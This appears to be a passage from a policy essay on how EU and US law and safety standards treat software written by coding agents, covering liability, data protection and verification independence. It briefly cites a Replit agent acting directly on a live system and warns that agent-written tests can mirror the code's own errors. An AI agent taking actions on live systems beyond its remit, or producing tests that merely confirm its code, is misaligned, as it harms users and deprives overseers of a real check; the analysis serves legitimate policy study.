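The Commission published non-binding guidance in July 2026. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that a manufacturer has to review whether new threats call for new tests, rather than simply repeat unchanged ones at intervals. This review matters when an agent derived the tests from the code, because those tests would keep passing however the threats changed. The guidance also treats anyone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. If an installer had an agent rewrite the controller's login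 and then sold the result, the installer would take on the manufacturer's duties for the modified parts, and for the whole product if the change affected its overall security.

When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw, it has 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours for a fuller notice. A final report is due 14 days after a fix is available. These deadlines also cover products sold before the main duties begin (Jones Day, 2026). A company whose engineers have never read the faulty code may struggle to describe the flaw in time.

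Some critical software falls outside the act. It doesn't cover a hospital's booking website unless the site supports a product that the act covers. It also doesn't appear to cover a controller that a water company writes for its own use, because the company doesn't supply it to anyone else. Coding agents make in-house software cheaper to write, so more software may fall outside these rules. A separate directive, NIS2, requires operators of essential services to manage their security risks, but it regulates the operator rather than each program.

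The EU's AI Act does little to fill this gap. It regulates AI systems, and an ordinary valve controller doesn't become an AI system just because a model wrote its code. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted changes to the act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly gave the EU more time.

### Data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to the hospital's website whoever wrote it. The hospital must protect patients' data with security appropriate to the risk and regularly test whether that security works. It must also be able to show that it complies, a duty called accountability. An organisation with no records can breach this duty even if no data leaks. Accountability is weaker than auditability, because the hospital usually writes the records itself and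 could rewrite them.

The GDPR doesn't mention AI-written code. For a site like Moltbook, the missing database rules would be a security failure whether the founder or the model had left them out. The law also applies when an agent reads live patient records while looking for a fault. The hospital then needs a contract with the vendor that processes them, and it can't keep personal data in a session log longer than necessary. To meet both this limit and an auditor's needs, it can delete the sensitive entries and keep their fingerprints.

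### US rules and guidance

The United States has no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act, so the duties depend on the industry. For aircraft, the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) tells developers to satisfy every DO-178C and DO-330 objective that applies to their software and to produce the documents that prove it. The circular predates coding agents and doesn't mention the code they write, but it still applies to that code. In the blog post *BWB and AI*, the consultancy JDA Solutions found no FAA rule on AI-generated aircraft designs and expects the agency to hold them to the existing safety requirements.

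Since February 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied medical device rules that incorporate ISO 13485, an international quality standard. Manufacturers must review and verify their designs, and validate the software they use to run their quality system. A coding agent might count as such software, depending on how the company uses it. In guidance from 2023, the FDA also asks companies to submit software requirements and test evidence when they seek approval. Its draft guidance on AI from January 2025 concerns devices that contain a model, not devices whose code a model wrote. A booking page is not normally a medical device, but US hospitals must protect patient data under HIPAA, a health privacy law.

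NIST's Secure Software Development Framework is voluntary and covers all kinds of software. Version 1.1, from 2022, recommends that producers protect code from tampering, review and test it, and keep provenance data for each release. It applies to AI-written code but doesn't mention it, and a 2024 supplement deals mainly with the development of AI models. Federal agencies used to require suppliers to sign a self-declaration that they followed practices from the framework. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew this requirement and let each agency decide what evidence to require.

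The official texts that address AI-generated work are narrower. EASA's conference paper deals with AI tools in aviation companies but is not a rule. The FAA's internal policy, *Generative AI Tools and Services*, makes the agency's contractors responsible for what they generate with AI. It would cover AI-written code that a contractor produces for the agency, but it does not govern aircraft certification.

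### Who answers for a fault

If the faulty valve rule is in a controller that the water company bought, and a burst main floods several homes, the supplier is the obvious party to hold responsible. EU countries are due to apply a new Product Liability Directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage from a defect, even if it was not careless. A householder would have to show the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not who or what wrote `>`.

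The directive also avoids part of the problem that subpostmasters faced with Horizon. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. However, this duty covers only evidence the manufacturer has, so the directive gives manufacturers that don't keep session logs little reason to start.

The water company may also be liable, for example if it raised the pressure limit or ignored a warning. If a patient record leaks, the hospital is usually held responsible first, because the GDPR puts the main duties on the organisation that decides how and why to use the data. The hospital can then try to recover its costs from the supplier under their contract.

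The vendor of the coding agent is the hardest party to hold liable. In its terms, the vendor normally tells customers to check the output and limits what they can claim. A householder whose home is flooded has no contract with the vendor, and would have to argue that the agent was a defective product or that its code was a component of the controller. No court appears to have settled either argument. The vendor's position is weaker if its agent acts directly on a live system, as Replit's did, because nobody has a chance to check the output first.

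Engineers' names appear in the records, but an employer usually pays for its staff's mistakes. Naming a person is still useful because someone has to take responsibility for a change before it goes in, as the Linux kernel's sign-off rule requires. Making that person responsible is unfair if the company gives them more code than anyone could read.

### Whether AI-written code needs rules of its own

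Bhave and colleagues conclude that nuclear quality requirements are largely compatible with AI-assisted work, and much of the evidence supports them. Safety standards already rely mainly on verification, and the law holds manufacturers responsible for code they didn't write. A rule for AI-written code alone would also be hard to enforce, since nobody can reliably detect such code and much of it is mixed with human-written code. Companies could avoid the rule by not labelling their code as AI-written.

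The strongest reason to change the standards is their definition of independence. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires someone other than the developer to carry out much of the verification. Suppose one engineer has a model write the valve code and a colleague has the same model write the tests. The project could appear to comply because two people took part, even though the code and the tests may contain the same misreading of the requirement. When DO-178C was written, there was no reason to expect that two engineers would have the same model do their work.

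Existing standards need an amendment rather than a separate set of rules for AI-written code. Standards bodies could require that a person use the requirements to derive or confirm the expected results of safety tests, and that projects record which tools produced the code and the tests. Both duties could apply to all code, so nobody would have to prove that a model wrote it. Projects should also keep any session logs.

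The larger gap is in software that no safety standard covers, such as the hospital's booking page. Its makers must keep data secure, but nobody routinely requires an independent check before release. This was already true when people wrote all the code. A rule that covered only AI-written code would still leave careless human work unchecked, so lawmakers should base the evidence they require on how much harm a failure could do.
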